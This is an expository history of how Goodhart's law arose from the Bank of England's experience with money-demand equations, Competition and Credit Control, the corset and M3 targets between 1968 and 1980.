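# The origin of Goodhart's law: British monetary policy and Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation

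## Why the Bank of England came to rely on money-demand equations, 1968 to 1972

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone in authority tries to use it for control. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, worked for seventeen years as a monetary adviser at the Bank of England. When he made the observation in 1975, he had in mind the link between the amount of money the British public held and the level of incomes and interest rates. The Bank had been estimating that link since 1968, and from 1971 it based a policy on it.

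### What a demand-for-money equation is for

Money has no natural boundary, so economists use several measures of it. M1, or narrow money, is currency plus bank deposits that the holder can withdraw on demand. M3, or broad money, adds time deposits, which pay interest and require notice before withdrawal, and certificates of deposit, tradable receipts for large fixed-term deposits. Velocity is the ratio of a year's income, in current pounds, to the money stock. An economy with an annual income of £50 billion and a money stock of £20 billion has a velocity of 2.5.

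A demand-for-money function is an equation that predicts how much money people and firms want to hold from income, prices and interest rates. The simplest version in the Bank's research was

M = a₀ + a₁Y + a₂r + u

where M is the money stock, Y is income in current pounds, r is the interest rate on some competing asset and u is an error term. The coefficient a₁ should come out positive, because people with larger incomes make larger payments. The coefficient a₂ should come out negative. A current account paid no interest, so the more an investor could earn elsewhere, the more it cost to leave money idle.

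A central bank can move short-term interest rates, but it cannot directly set how much money the public holds. A money-demand equation links the two. Officials take a forecast of income, choose how fast they want money to grow, and solve the equation for the interest rate. This method depends on the equation's coefficients staying stable. If they change, setting the calculated rate will produce a different quantity of money from the one officials intended.

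Monetarists, the economists around Milton Friedman, held that growth in money drives growth in money incomes and eventually prices. They had a more basic reason to need a stable demand for money. If velocity is unstable, a given stock of money is compatible with almost any level of spending, so a government that controls the stock does little to control spending. In *The 1981 Budget*, the historian Duncan Needham cites the monetarist David Laidler, who called a stable demand for money the sine qua non of the doctrine.

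### From the Radcliffe Report to the Bank's own estimates

British officials began the 1960s doubting that they could manage spending by controlling the money supply. The Radcliffe Committee, which reported on the monetary system in 1959, concluded that the supply of money "is not by itself a reliable policy measure". It argued that a developed financial system contains many assets almost as good as money. If the authorities squeezed the money supply, people would shift into these substitutes, interest rates would rise a little, and spending would carry on much as before. The authorities therefore managed demand mainly through taxes and public spending, and when they acted on the banks, they limited lending.

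The International Monetary Fund (IMF), from which Britain borrowed repeatedly, pressed for a rethink. After the devaluation of the pound in November 1967, the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told the Fund that he expected the money supply to grow by less in 1968 than in 1967. In 1969 his successor, Roy Jenkins, accepted a £400 million ceiling on domestic credit expansion, a measure that adjusts money growth for the financing of the balance of payments. Because the Fund's approach assumed that the demand for money was stable, the Bank set up a Money Supply Group in late 1968 to find out whether this was true in Britain. The group's members were not monetarists when they began. Needham found a note of January 1969 in which Goodhart admitted that evidence against the monetarists, whom he called "neo-quantity theorists", did not displease him.

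The group's main paper, Goodhart and Crockett's *The importance of money*, appeared in 1970. It reduced much of the dispute between Keynesians and monetarists to a question about what people substitute for money. When tomato soup gets expensive, the two economists observed, people buy oxtail soup, not company securities. Keynesians thought money likewise had a narrow range of close substitutes, financial assets such as short-term deposits, while monetarists thought it was a substitute for all assets, including houses and refrigerators. The two views could be tested by measuring the interest-elasticity of the demand for money, which is the percentage change in money holdings that goes with a 1% change in interest rates. A very high elasticity would vindicate Radcliffe, and an elasticity of zero would support the strictest monetarists.

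Most British and American estimates of the interest elasticity of money demand fell between -0.1 and -1.0. Goodhart and Crockett calculated that if interest rates rose by a tenth, say from 4.0% to 4.4%, money balances would fall by £150 million at one end of the range and by £1,500 million at the other. That range was wide for guiding policy, but it ruled out both extremes, in particular the Radcliffe view that the public could economise on money almost without limit.

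Their own equations for Britain took some coaxing. In the simple form above, the interest-rate coefficient had the wrong sign in four versions out of six. They then assumed that people close only a fraction of the gap between actual and desired balances each quarter, and the signs came right. With a short-term interest rate, the fitted equation for M3 was

log M3 = constant + 0.24 log Y − 0.58 log(1 + r) + 0.83 log M3 (previous quarter)

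The last coefficient implies that holders closed 17% of any gap in a quarter. If the short rate rose from 5% to 6%, M3 would be about 0.5% lower than otherwise at the end of the first quarter, and eventually about 3% lower. Central bankers want estimates like this, but this one was based on six and a half years of quarterly figures, and the coefficient on income was less than twice its standard error.

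Changes in money tended to come before changes in income. Goodhart and Crockett took this as prima facie evidence that money was the cause, but they acknowledged that timing alone did not prove it, since visits to travel agents also come before holidays. In the 1960s the Bank habitually bought government bonds when their price was weak, and so supplied extra money whenever rising incomes made people want it. The statistical relationship therefore reflected the Bank's habits as well as the public's. Goodhart and Crockett gave two warnings that contain much of the thinking behind Goodhart's law, five years before it appeared. They wrote that past stability in velocity did not guarantee future stability if the authorities altered "the rules of the game". They also warned that the demand-for-money equations, which were estimated from years when the authorities were not trying hard to control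 money, might be a poor guide once they did.

The Governor, Leslie O'Brien, made the same point publicly in a December 1970 lecture, which the Bank printed as *Monetary management in the United Kingdom* (1970). He argued that the authorities had broadly accommodated the rising demand for money for twenty years, so associations from that period could not show what would happen under radically different policies. He was watching the monetary aggregates as "guidelines for overall policy rather than as targets".

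Further research made the equations look more usable. Price, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972), estimated demand separately for persons and companies. Persons responded to the yield on long-term government bonds and made about 40% of the desired adjustment within a quarter, which is far more believable than the very slow adjustment in the earlier estimates. Companies adjusted faster and responded to short-term rates. Separating the two groups improved the predictive power of the M3 equations by over 10%.

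Individuals also appeared to treat money as a luxury, increasing their holdings by over 2% when their real income rose by 1%. Price concluded that rapid monetary growth might be restrictive when output was rising strongly, because people would want to hold so much of their extra income as money. The equation for companies was less reliable, and its coefficients changed noticeably with the choice of years. Even so, Price judged equations of this type accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Officials could use them to see which combinations of money growth and interest rates were available at a given level of income.

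### Competition and Credit Control

While this research was going on, the Bank was looking for a way to end its existing controls. From 1965, the authorities set ceilings on bank lending more or less continuously. The London and Scottish clearing banks, the large deposit banks that ran the payments system, also operated a cartel in the 1960s. They agreed on the interest rates they would pay on deposits and the minimum they would charge on loans, and both moved closely with Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate.

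Lending ceilings worked quickly and everyone understood them, but they kept efficient banks from growing at the expense of less efficient ones. Borrowers whom the clearing banks turned away also went elsewhere. By 1970, banks outside the cartel held close to £3,000 million of residents' sterling deposits, around a fifth of the total.

On 14 May 1971 the Bank of England published its alternative, *Competition and credit control*. Goodhart, in a later paper of the same title, called this a landmark and a decisive break with direct controls. The proposals took effect that September and fitted together as follows.

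- The authorities would drop the ceilings on lending, and the clearing banks would give up their agreements on interest rates.
- Every bank would hold reserve assets, such as balances at the Bank of England, Treasury bills and government bonds close to maturity, worth at least 12½% of its sterling deposits.
- The Bank could call on all banks alike for Special Deposits, funds that they had to lodge with it at the Treasury bill rate.
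- The Bank would no longer buy government bonds on request unless they had a year or less to run.

Once rationing ended, the Bank had to control money growth through interest rates. If money was growing too fast, it would raise Bank Rate. More expensive loans would discourage borrowing, and since a bank creates a deposit when it lends, deposits would grow more slowly. Higher yields would also tempt savers to move out of deposits and into government bonds, which reduces M3. The Bank no longer stood ready to buy bonds from anyone who wanted to sell, a practice that had created new deposits whenever bondholders chose to sell. The Chancellor, Anthony Barber, explained to the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, that the system would act on the money supply as a whole and rely more on changes in interest rates. The Bank needed the demand-for-money equations to estimate how large those changes should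 be.

Goodhart saw at least part of the difficulty with this before the scheme was public. In an internal paper of 25 February 1971, which Needham cites from the Bank's archive, he argued that the coming structural changes were a reason to concentrate on M1. This was presumably because M3 includes deposits that pay interest. Under the cartel, the rate on these deposits, known as money's own rate, followed Bank Rate by convention, so the equations did not need a separate term for it. Once banks could bid freely for deposits, the own rate might rise along with other rates, and savers would then have no reason to move their money elsewhere. M1 was less exposed to this problem because it consisted largely of balances that earned no interest.

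A power to cap deposit rates would have been another defence. The Bank of England left room in its document for "some limits on the terms offered for savings deposits", but for a different reason. It said that banks might draw savings away from building societies, which financed house purchase, and from the savings banks.

### The forecast that became a target

Barber's Budget of March 1972 aimed at real growth of 5%. The Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20% over the financial year to accommodate the Budget without a significant rise in interest rates. That figure was unprecedented, but not surprising from equations of this kind. Price's long-run estimate implied that 5% growth in real income alone would raise persons' money holdings by 11% to 12%, before any allowance for inflation.

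Officials then turned the forecast into a target. In a Treasury memorandum of 26 April 1972, quoted by Needham, Frank Cassell wrote that the Chancellor had accepted advice to direct policy towards "a target rate of growth of money supply of about 20%". Cassell attributed the figure to the Bank's equations. Heath disliked raising interest rates, and on Needham's reading the officials wanted a target so that, if M3 grew faster than 20%, they would have grounds for asking him to raise Bank Rate. Barber did not mention the number in his Budget speech. The first published M3 target did not come until 22 July 1976, when a Labour Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced 12% for 1976/77.

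Historians disagree about how much the unpublished figures meant. In *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*, Needham argues that the Bank and the Treasury were following money supply objectives from 1971, two years earlier than other scholars had recognised, and that it is therefore wrong to describe British monetary policy as simple neglect. His evidence includes the Cassell memorandum, a February 1971 meeting at which Sir Douglas Allen, the head of the Treasury, told colleagues to assume that they still wanted a numerical target, and an objective of 3% a quarter for M3 in that year's Budget speech.

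In *Nonmonetary and monetary explanations for inflation*, a reply in the *Financial History Review*, Oliver (2024) accepts that there were experiments but denies that they amounted to a monetary policy against inflation. Ministers and most officials still believed that wages drove prices, and they looked to pay agreements to stop prices rising. His earlier chapter, *The long road to 1981*, gives some of the best evidence for this. In October 1970 Treasury officials listed objections to money supply targets even for internal use, including that they did not know the right growth rate. In March 1971 Cassell himself drafted a speech that presented the lack of a full-year target as a virtue.

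The 1972 memorandum seems to settle whether a target existed, since it contains a number, a period, a source for the number and the Chancellor's consent. The evidence for 1971 is weaker, because a quarterly rate in a speech is far from a commitment. Oliver's argument is stronger on what the target could achieve. It could restrain M3 only if someone raised interest rates when M3 grew faster than the target, and that decision lay with Heath. He blamed inflation on wages and, as Needham also shows, feared that more expensive mortgages would wreck his negotiations with the unions.

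## How the equations failed, 1971 to 1974

M3 grew by 27% in the financial year 1972/73, against the target of 20%. For 1973/74 officials set an unpublished objective of "not more than 15%", but M3 grew by 25%.

Heath's resistance to higher interest rates is the obvious explanation. Needham found that, besides worrying about the pay talks, Heath feared people would see higher rates as a return to "stop-go", the 1960s pattern of expanding the economy and then braking to protect the pound. Employers also objected to higher rates. In July 1972 the president of the Confederation of British Industry complained that a rise in the banks' base rates to 7% would damage the chances of an agreement on inflation. Some ministers still wanted slower money growth. Terence Higgins, the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, thought 15% was too high for 1973/74 and asked for 13%. But in November 1973 Barber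 told the Governor, by now Gordon Richardson, to find a way to control money growth without higher interest rates. The Bank responded with the corset, a scheme that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast.

Low interest rates can explain why M3 overshot its targets, but not why the equations failed. If a demand-for-money equation still holds, it will predict the fast money growth that occurred when given the actual interest rates, income and prices. An economist at the Bank ran this test in 1974.

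### Hacche's test

Graham Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom: experience since 1971*, began with the amount of money people want to hold:

log M*ₜ = a₀ + a₁ log Yₜ + log Pₜ + a₂ log(1 + rₜ)

M* is desired money, Y is real income, P is the price level, r is the interest rate on a competing asset and t is the quarter. The price level has a coefficient of one because Hacche assumed that when prices double, people eventually want twice as much money. He measured real income as total spending on final goods and services at 1970 prices. In the M3 equation, r is the rate on three-month deposits with local authorities, which competed with banks for large sums.

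Like Goodhart and Crockett, he assumed that people adjust only gradually:

log Mₜ − log Mₜ₋₁ = (1 − γ)(log M*ₜ − log Mₜ₋₁)

M without the star is the money they actually hold, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures their inertia. In each quarter they close a fraction 1 − γ of the remaining gap. Substituting the first equation into the second removes M*, which no one can observe, and leaves something that can be estimated:

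log Mₜ = b₀ + b₁ log Yₜ + (1 − γ) log Pₜ + b₂ log(1 + rₜ) + γ log Mₜ₋₁

Each b is the matching a multiplied by 1 − γ. Hacche fitted this to quarterly figures from the fourth quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, when the new system came in. For M3 he obtained

log M3 = constant + 0.162 log Y + 0.359 log P − 0.513 log(1 + r) + 0.641 log M3 (previous quarter)

The coefficient of 0.641 on lagged money means that each quarter holders closed about 36% of any gap between the money they held and the money they wanted. If they wanted an extra £100 million, they would add about £36 million in the first quarter and about £83 million within a year. A rise in the short rate from 5% to 6% would lower M3 by about 0.5% in the first quarter, as in Goodhart and Crockett's equation, but by only about 1.4% in the end, less than half their figure.

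He then ran the equation forward over the ten quarters from the end of 1971 to the start of 1974. The test was lenient because he used the previous quarter's actual money stock for each forecast, so errors did not carry over from one quarter to the next. The equation's standard error was 0.95%. If the equation still held, its forecasts should have missed by more than twice that amount in about one quarter in twenty.

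It missed by more than that in eight quarters out of ten, each time predicting too little money. M3 was growing by an average of nearly 6% a quarter, so each of these errors equalled at least about a third of a typical quarter's growth. The forecasts for companies' holdings of M3 were even worse, with an error of over 11% in the third quarter of 1973.

The M1 equation did much better. It also tended to underpredict, but only two of its ten errors were significant, and it followed some sharp swings in M1 during 1973. The equation for persons' holdings of M3 worked well until early 1973, with one significant error in six quarters, and then went steadily wrong.

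Growth in the different measures of money also diverged. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 rose by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%. Interest rates were rising, which should have made people economise on money and so raised velocity. The velocity of M1 did rise, but that of M3 fell steeply.

### Why companies held so much money

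The contrast between M1 and M3 suggested that the problem was with interest-bearing deposits. Before September 1971 the clearing banks paid 2% below Bank Rate on deposit accounts, whatever other borrowers were offering. A company with £1 million to spare could usually earn more elsewhere. After the reform the clearing banks began bidding for "wholesale" deposits (large sums placed in the money market) and issued certificates of deposit in their own names for the first time. Certificates held outside the banking system rose from about £420 million in the autumn of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972.

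This changed how a rise in interest rates affected M3. Once banks raised their wholesale deposit rates when other rates rose, a company treasurer had no reason to take money out of M3, but the equation had no term for the interest paid on money itself. Hacche had tried the clearing banks' deposit rate and a money-market rate as that term, using data up to 1971, and neither had a significant effect.

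He pointed to Canada for support. A 1967 law had abolished the Canadian banks' interest-rate cartel, and for the next two years Canadian money measures departed from their past behaviour in much the same way. The ranking of his own four equations also fitted, since the less wholesale money a measure contained, the better its equation forecast. That evidence is weaker because the statisticians could not tell how many certificates individuals owned, and attributed them all to companies and financial institutions.

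Competition for deposits also led to the merry-go-round, which Hacche called "round tripping". Banks tied overdraft rates to their base rates, which they changed slowly, but paid market rates for wholesale deposits, which could jump within days. The best corporate customers borrowed at 1 percentage point above base rate. If base rate was 7% and certificates of deposit paid 8.5%, such a company could borrow £10 million at 8%, buy certificates with it and make £50,000 a year. Bank lending and M3 would each rise by £10 million without any extra spending on goods or services.

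The gap between the two rates turned negative several times in 1972 and 1973. Even when the gap was positive but narrow, borrowing to hold deposits was cheap, and firms that expected the government to bring back lending ceilings had a reason to draw on their overdrafts while they could. The Bank wanted a sharp rise in market rates to slow M3, but it could make M3 grow faster while base rates lagged behind.

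It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the merry-go-round. In early work, economists at the Bank added a variable that measured the profit on a round trip whenever there was one. It was statistically significant, but its estimated effect accounted for an implausibly large part of 1972's monetary growth, so they dropped it. Hacche thought round tripping caused violent short-term movements and probably had little lasting effect. M3 growth slowed in early 1974 partly because companies were unwinding these positions.

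Hacche re-estimated the M3 equation with and without an own rate, using figures to the end of 1972, which added five quarters of the new system. Without an own rate, the coefficient on lagged money rose from 0.641 to 1.013. This made no sense, because a value above one means that holders move away from their desired balances instead of towards them. He then added the rate on certificates of deposit from the end of 1971, with zero for the earlier years. The coefficient on lagged money fell to 0.824, the own rate had a significant positive effect, and only one of five forecasts for 1973 and early 1974 was significantly wrong.

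The repair is less convincing because Hacche tried four versions of the own rate and chose among them partly by how well they forecast the same quarters he then used to judge the equation. The long-run effect of income on M3 also more than doubled in the new equation, so something besides the own rate had changed. Certificates of deposit also had a tax advantage until the 1973 Budget removed it. Hacche acknowledged most of this and warned that it was "unwise to be confident in the survival of stable demand-for-money relationships" when the rules for banks change. Goodhart would make a similar point in Sydney ten months later, although Hacche was writing about regulation, not control.

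### Whether the demand for money really collapsed

The economists Michael Artis, then a professor at Swansea, and Mervyn Lewis, a visitor from Adelaide, argued in *The Banker* in March 1974 that the demand for money might be stable after all. They thought the equations had failed because the public held more money than it wanted. According to *Michael John Artis* (2017), an obituary by Goodhart and Lewis, Artis and Lewis fitted twelve versions of the standard equation to data up to the end of 1970. The forecasts were quite good for 1971 but disastrously bad for 1972 and the first half of 1973, for M1 as well as M3. Allowing for certificates of deposit, the own rate and the variability of bond prices did not remove the errors.

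Artis and Lewis distinguished between holding money and demanding it. Somebody must hold every pound in existence, but that person may have received it unexpectedly and be about to get rid of it. The standard equations assumed that the public could always obtain the money it wanted and no more, because the Bank fixed interest rates and let the quantity adjust. This was reasonable for the 1960s. But in 1972 the government was running expansionary budgets, the pound was floating, the ceilings on bank lending had gone and the Bank had stopped supporting the bond market. New money could arrive faster than people could spend it or move it into other assets, leaving them with more than they wanted to hold, which economists call being "off the demand curve".

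Hacche replied in a footnote with four objections.

- Why was there no excess of M1?
- Why did persons hold no excess M3 in 1972?
- If companies were stuck with money they did not want, why were they borrowing so heavily from the banks and investing less than forecasters expected?
- How could an excess arise at all, when the Bank still worked by influencing interest rates and did not control the quantity of money directly?

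The question about company borrowing is the hardest for Artis and Lewis to answer, because a firm that borrows to buy a certificate of deposit plainly wants the certificate. The question about M1 is weaker than it seems, because the M1 equations failed in Artis and Lewis's tests too. Coghlan reported in a 1978 Bank study, *A transactions demand for money*, that Hacche's M1 equation also broke down when data from later years were added.

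The last objection assumes too much, because the borrower wants the loan but soon passes the deposit to whoever sold them a house or a machine, and the seller never asked for a larger bank balance. Such unplanned deposits became more common after lending ceilings ended. Artis and Lewis expected people to spend surplus money, raising asset prices, incomes and imports, and house prices did more than double during the boom. In a later model, they estimated that incomes made 90% of the adjustment to a change in the money stock within twenty months. The two accounts are compatible, because companies could want more interest-bearing money while house sellers held more money than they had planned. The own rate better explains why M3 grew faster than M1, and excess money better explains the property boom.

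Coghlan raised a more awkward possibility, which was that the equations had never been stable and so could not have broken down. He worked on M1 with figures running to the end of 1976. Taking the standard kind of equation, he fitted it to 1964–70, then to 1964–71, and so on, adding a year at a time. If the relationship was stable, the answers should have stayed about the same. The long-run effect on M1 of a 1% rise in real income came out as follows:

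| Data from 1964 to the end of | Long-run effect on M1 of 1% more real income |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.89% |
| 1971 | 0.53% |
| 1972 | 1.22% |
| 1973 | 0.29% |
| 1974 | −0.05% |
| 1975 | 0.73% |
| 1976 | 0.98% |

The estimates vary from the beginning, and adding 1971 alone cuts the figure by two-fifths. The series ending in 1970 had only twenty-eight observations, and in the 1960s income and prices rose together so steadily that it was barely possible to separate their effects statistically. Estimates for broad money were also unstable. Price had found that persons' money holdings rose by over 2% for each 1% rise in real income, but Hacche, with revised data and a different measure of income, found 0.93%. The estimated increase in persons' demand for money after 5% real growth therefore fell from 11% or 12% to less than 5%. A 20% target based on such equations would have been unreliable even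 if the banks had continued to operate as before.

Coghlan suggested that careful economists had called the demand for money stable because they were comparing their results with Radcliffe's extreme view. By that standard, a well-fitting equation with a modest interest-rate effect did look stable. Few had asked the much stricter question of whether its coefficients stayed the same from one set of years to another.

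His own remedy was to let income, prices and interest rates each affect M1 with a different delay, where earlier studies had mostly forced the same delay on all three. Income then had its full effect, close to one for one, within about six months. Prices had no effect in the first quarter, but their effect overshot in the next and settled within nine months. This equation showed no break in the early 1970s, and it correctly predicted the rapid growth of M1 in 1977, a year he had left out of the estimation. He conceded that the old M3 relationship did seem to have broken down.

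His result for M1 does not count against Goodhart's law because, as he observed, the authorities had not tried to control M1. They had tried to control M3, and the equation for M3 was the one that failed. But M3 was also the measure that included many interest-bearing deposits, so the British figures cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of letting banks compete.

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon blamed the failure of the M3 equations on the method used to estimate them. Their paper, *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance* (1978), took as its example the Bank's study, in which Hacche had estimated his equations from quarter-to-quarter changes to avoid being misled by series that all trend upwards. He had also applied a standard correction when the errors in successive quarters were related. Muscatelli (1989), in *Feedback and Forward-Looking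 Models of the Demand for Money*, sets out the objections. An equation purely in changes implies that the levels of money and income have no lasting relationship. Related errors may also mean that the equation has the wrong delays, in which case the economist should rebuild it rather than correct for the errors.

Hendry and Mizon started with an equation containing many lags and removed those the data did not support. Their preferred version for M3 explains the quarterly change in real money, and one of its terms is

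−0.23 × (log of real money − log of real income, previous quarter)

Economists call this an error-correction term. When money is high relative to income, the term lowers money growth in the next quarter, so the two levels cannot drift apart indefinitely. Oddly, a rise in the interest rate in this equation increases real money in the same quarter and lowers it only a year later. Hacche had suggested that this happens because people who see rates rise may expect further rises, sell their bonds before the price falls and hold the proceeds as money.

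Equations of this family have held up well. Hendry and Ericsson (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of U.K. Money Demand*, built one from annual figures that Friedman and Anna Schwartz had compiled for 1878 to 1975. Ericsson, Hendry and Prestwich (1997), in *The Demand for Broad Money in the United Kingdom, 1878-1993*, extended the data by eighteen turbulent years and found that the equation's coefficients stayed constant. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimated a function for £M3, the sterling part of M3, over 1964 to 1985. The function showed no sign of a break caused by Competition and Credit Control, and it forecast the last five years of that period well.

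"Collapse" fairly describes what happened to the equations the Bank was using, but it is too strong a word for the demand for money. The later equations are stable because they account for what had changed. Taylor included the interest rate on new high-interest cheque accounts, and Ericsson and colleagues needed a measure of credit deregulation. Officials in 1972 could not estimate such effects because their data came entirely from the years of the cartel and held almost no information about how depositors would behave once banks competed for them.

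Even a stable equation might not have served the monetarists' purpose. A government that tries to control inflation through the money supply needs a stable equation that predicts prices from money. Hendry and Ericsson found that their equation was constant only when current prices were among the variables explaining money, and that it lost this constancy when inverted to predict prices.

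## The 1975 Sydney paper and the targets that followed

In July 1975 British inflation was above 25%, and the Bank of England no longer had an M3 equation it could trust. That month the Reserve Bank of Australia held a conference on monetary economics in Sydney. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), one of his two papers in the conference volumes, Goodhart reviewed four years of Competition and Credit Control, an experience he called "troublesome and at times unhappy". He thought other countries might learn from it.

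Goodhart went back to the reasoning behind the reform. The Bank's early research had led officials to conclude that the growth of the monetary aggregates should be their chief intermediate objective, a target they pursue because they expect it to lead to what they really want, such as lower inflation. In a passage Needham quotes, Goodhart conceded that the "monetarist edifice" rested largely on a stable and predictable demand-for-money function, and that experience since the 1960s had "revealed weakness in this foundation". This understated the problem, since the equation had missed badly in eight quarters out of ten.

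The remark that made the paper famous is an aside. Goodhart wrote that "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He already called this "Goodhart's Law" and introduced it with the word "Ignoring", according to the passage that *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025) quotes from the economists Chrystal and Mizen. McIntyre (2000) places the remark on page 96 of the 1984 reprint, and Needham gives the same page for Goodhart's summary of what the Bank had concluded from its research. Goodhart was probably describing what officials had believed in 1971 and noting in passing what they had overlooked.

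### What the sentence means

An observed statistical regularity is a pattern in past data, such as the link between M3, income and interest rates. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend on the institutions of the period when the data were collected. In his example, couples buy wedding rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales might help to predict births. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

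"Collapse" refers to the relationship, not the quantity of money. M3 was growing very fast when the equation for it collapsed. "Tend to" allows for exceptions, which makes the law more plausible but also harder to refute.

"Pressure" means that the authorities are trying to move something or hold it to a figure, where before they only watched it. The amount of pressure probably matters. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, points out that changing habits has costs for people. They may ignore a small change in policy, but a series of them can eventually make a response worthwhile.

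The phrase "for control purposes" distinguishes using a statistical relationship to steer the economy from using it to forecast. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, recalls that when he was a junior economist at the Bank, its most robust money-demand equation predicted the demand for banknotes from consumer spending. The Bank used it to plan production at its printing works in Essex. Nobody was trying to control spending by printing fewer notes, so the law gave no reason to expect this relationship to fail.

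### Dates and wordings

Citations of "Problems of Monetary Management" give different dates. Library records and most writers date it to 1975, the year of the conference, but *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists the conference papers as two volumes published in 1976, containing revised versions of seven papers from the conference and two additional ones. The first volume also includes Goodhart's "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street", named after the Bank of England's address. According to footnote 36 in the bibliography, "Problems of Monetary Management" contains the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law.

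The version most readers can find is the reprint (Goodhart 1984), which is the chapter *Problems of Monetary Management* in his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. Its notes cite an article from November 1980, so it is not identical to the original.

Reference works often credit the 1975 paper with a different sentence. In this version, "whenever a government seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity" for control, the regularity "will collapse". Goodhart's later quotation of the law does not mention a government, so this is probably a paraphrase presented as a quotation. It is also stronger than his wording because it omits "tend to". Another version comes from the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a British household reference book. McIntyre quotes its explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets.

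### Targets without an equation

The Labour government that took office in March 1974 promised only to keep M3 growing no faster than national income in current pounds, or money income. High inflation made this easy. In 1975/76 M3 grew by 9% and money income by 26%. But in July 1975, the month of the Sydney conference, the government limited pay rises to £6 a week, hoping to bring inflation below 10%. Needham points out that if this worked, money income would grow by about 13%, while officials expected M3 to grow by 15.4%, so the government would miss its monetary objective.

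Some officials wanted a published target for reasons largely unrelated to economists' equations. In September 1975 Kit McMahon, a director of the Bank, wrote that a target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck" on public spending. Healey announced his 12% target for M3 in July 1976, during a sterling crisis, and later wrote that he had done so "largely to placate the financial markets".

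According to Hotson, officials knew from the start that they had no econometric model of M3 that was good enough for policy. They relied on an accounting identity instead:

change in £M3 = public sector borrowing − government bonds sold outside the banks + sterling bank lending + net inflows from abroad

If the public sector borrows £9 billion and sells £6 billion of bonds to savers, while banks lend £4 billion and nothing flows in from abroad, £M3 rises by £7 billion. This relationship is true by definition, so it cannot collapse. But it doesn't show how much companies will borrow at a given interest rate, or how a rise in £M3 will affect prices.

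In his 1982 conference paper *Setting monetary objectives*, Fforde, the Bank's former Home Director, explains why this was still attractive. The identity connected the money target to the budget deficit, bank lending and external flows, so the government could present them all as one policy. M1 had no such connection. In November 1977 the Bank proposed adding a target for M1 to the one for £M3, since the equation for M1 was still fairly reliable. Michael Bridgeman at the Treasury objected that one of the M1 target's main attractions for the Governor was a stronger say over interest rates.

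Goodhart acknowledged the missing evidence only inside the Bank. In a note of 31 January 1977 about a draft article on the corset for the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin*, he said that the stable relationship between money and money incomes, which had always been weaker in Britain than in the United States, had "recently largely collapsed". He added that, as the authorities had just moved towards monetary targets, it was perhaps "not the best time to make a big splash" about it. The government had announced its first £M3 range the month before, alongside an agreement with the IMF for another loan. Later in 1977 Coghlan and his colleague Lesley Smith reported internally that they could find no simple single equation for M3.

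Goodhart still supported targets. Hotson remembers him arguing that politicians almost always wanted to delay a rise in interest rates, whether for a party conference or the Queen's Speech, and that a target might counteract this. Officials had wanted the unpublished target of 1972 for much the same reason. A target can put pressure on ministers even if the equation behind it has failed, as long as they and the financial markets take the number seriously.

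Needham gives the results under Labour's £M3 ranges:

| Financial year | Target range for £M3 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1976/77 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977/78 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978/79 | 8–12% | 11% |

The overshoot in 1977/78 came partly from the exchange rate. Confidence had returned, money was flowing into Britain, and the authorities were buying foreign currency and cutting interest rates to stop the pound from rising too far. Fforde describes how this policy "collided" with the monetary target and how the government abandoned the policy. These results measure how well officials controlled £M3. Goodhart's law is about whether £M3 still had a predictable relationship with income and interest rates, and by Goodhart's own account it did not.

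### The corset

The corset shows more directly how control can distort a measure. Its prime objective, according to a Bank paper of 29 November 1973 that Needham quotes, was "quite simply, to contain the growth of M3". Officials used their unpublished M3 objectives to work out how fast interest-bearing deposits could grow. They published the resulting thresholds and penalised banks that exceeded them.

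This gave banks a reason to bid less aggressively for wholesale deposits, which made the merry-go-round less profitable. Richardson discussed the results in a 1978 Bank of England lecture, *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy*. After the scheme began, the gap between the rates banks charged on loans and the rates they paid on wholesale deposits widened, and wholesale deposits grew more slowly. Sterling M3 grew by about 10% a year from 1974 to 1976. Richardson admitted that it was hard to know how much of the change in wholesale deposits the corset had caused.

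Banks could also keep within the thresholds by moving business elsewhere. If a bank lends a company £1 million, total deposits rise by £1 million. If the company instead raises the money by selling a commercial bill, a short-term IOU, to an investor who pays from an existing deposit, £M3 does not change, even though the investor now holds something almost as good as a deposit. Needham says that lending moved into the bill market, the wholesale markets and the clearing banks' overseas branches, and that the corset's designers knew its effect on the £M3 figures was only cosmetic.

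Exchange controls had limited how much lending British banks could divert to their branches abroad. The new Conservative government abolished them in October 1979, and Fforde thought this made direct credit controls "virtually useless". That July, Goodhart had seen the same danger if the authorities instead tried to limit lending by squeezing the banks' reserves. Without exchange controls, he wrote, business would go offshore "with a vengeance".

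In March 1980 the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, announced that the corset would end in June. The Bank expected £M3 to rise by about 3% as business came back to the banks, but it rose by 5% in July alone. Part of this growth was existing credit that had previously been outside the measure. The corset had therefore made £M3 growth look too low while it was in force and too high after it ended. Even after officials allowed for the returning business, £M3 was still growing at an annual rate of 16%.

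### The Medium-Term Financial Strategy

The July figures were embarrassing because the government had recently made £M3 the centre of its policy against inflation. The Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which Howe published with his March 1980 Budget, set a target range of 7–11% for £M3 growth in 1980/81. Davies (2012) notes in *The Evolution of British Monetarism* that the range was to fall to 4–8% by 1983/84.

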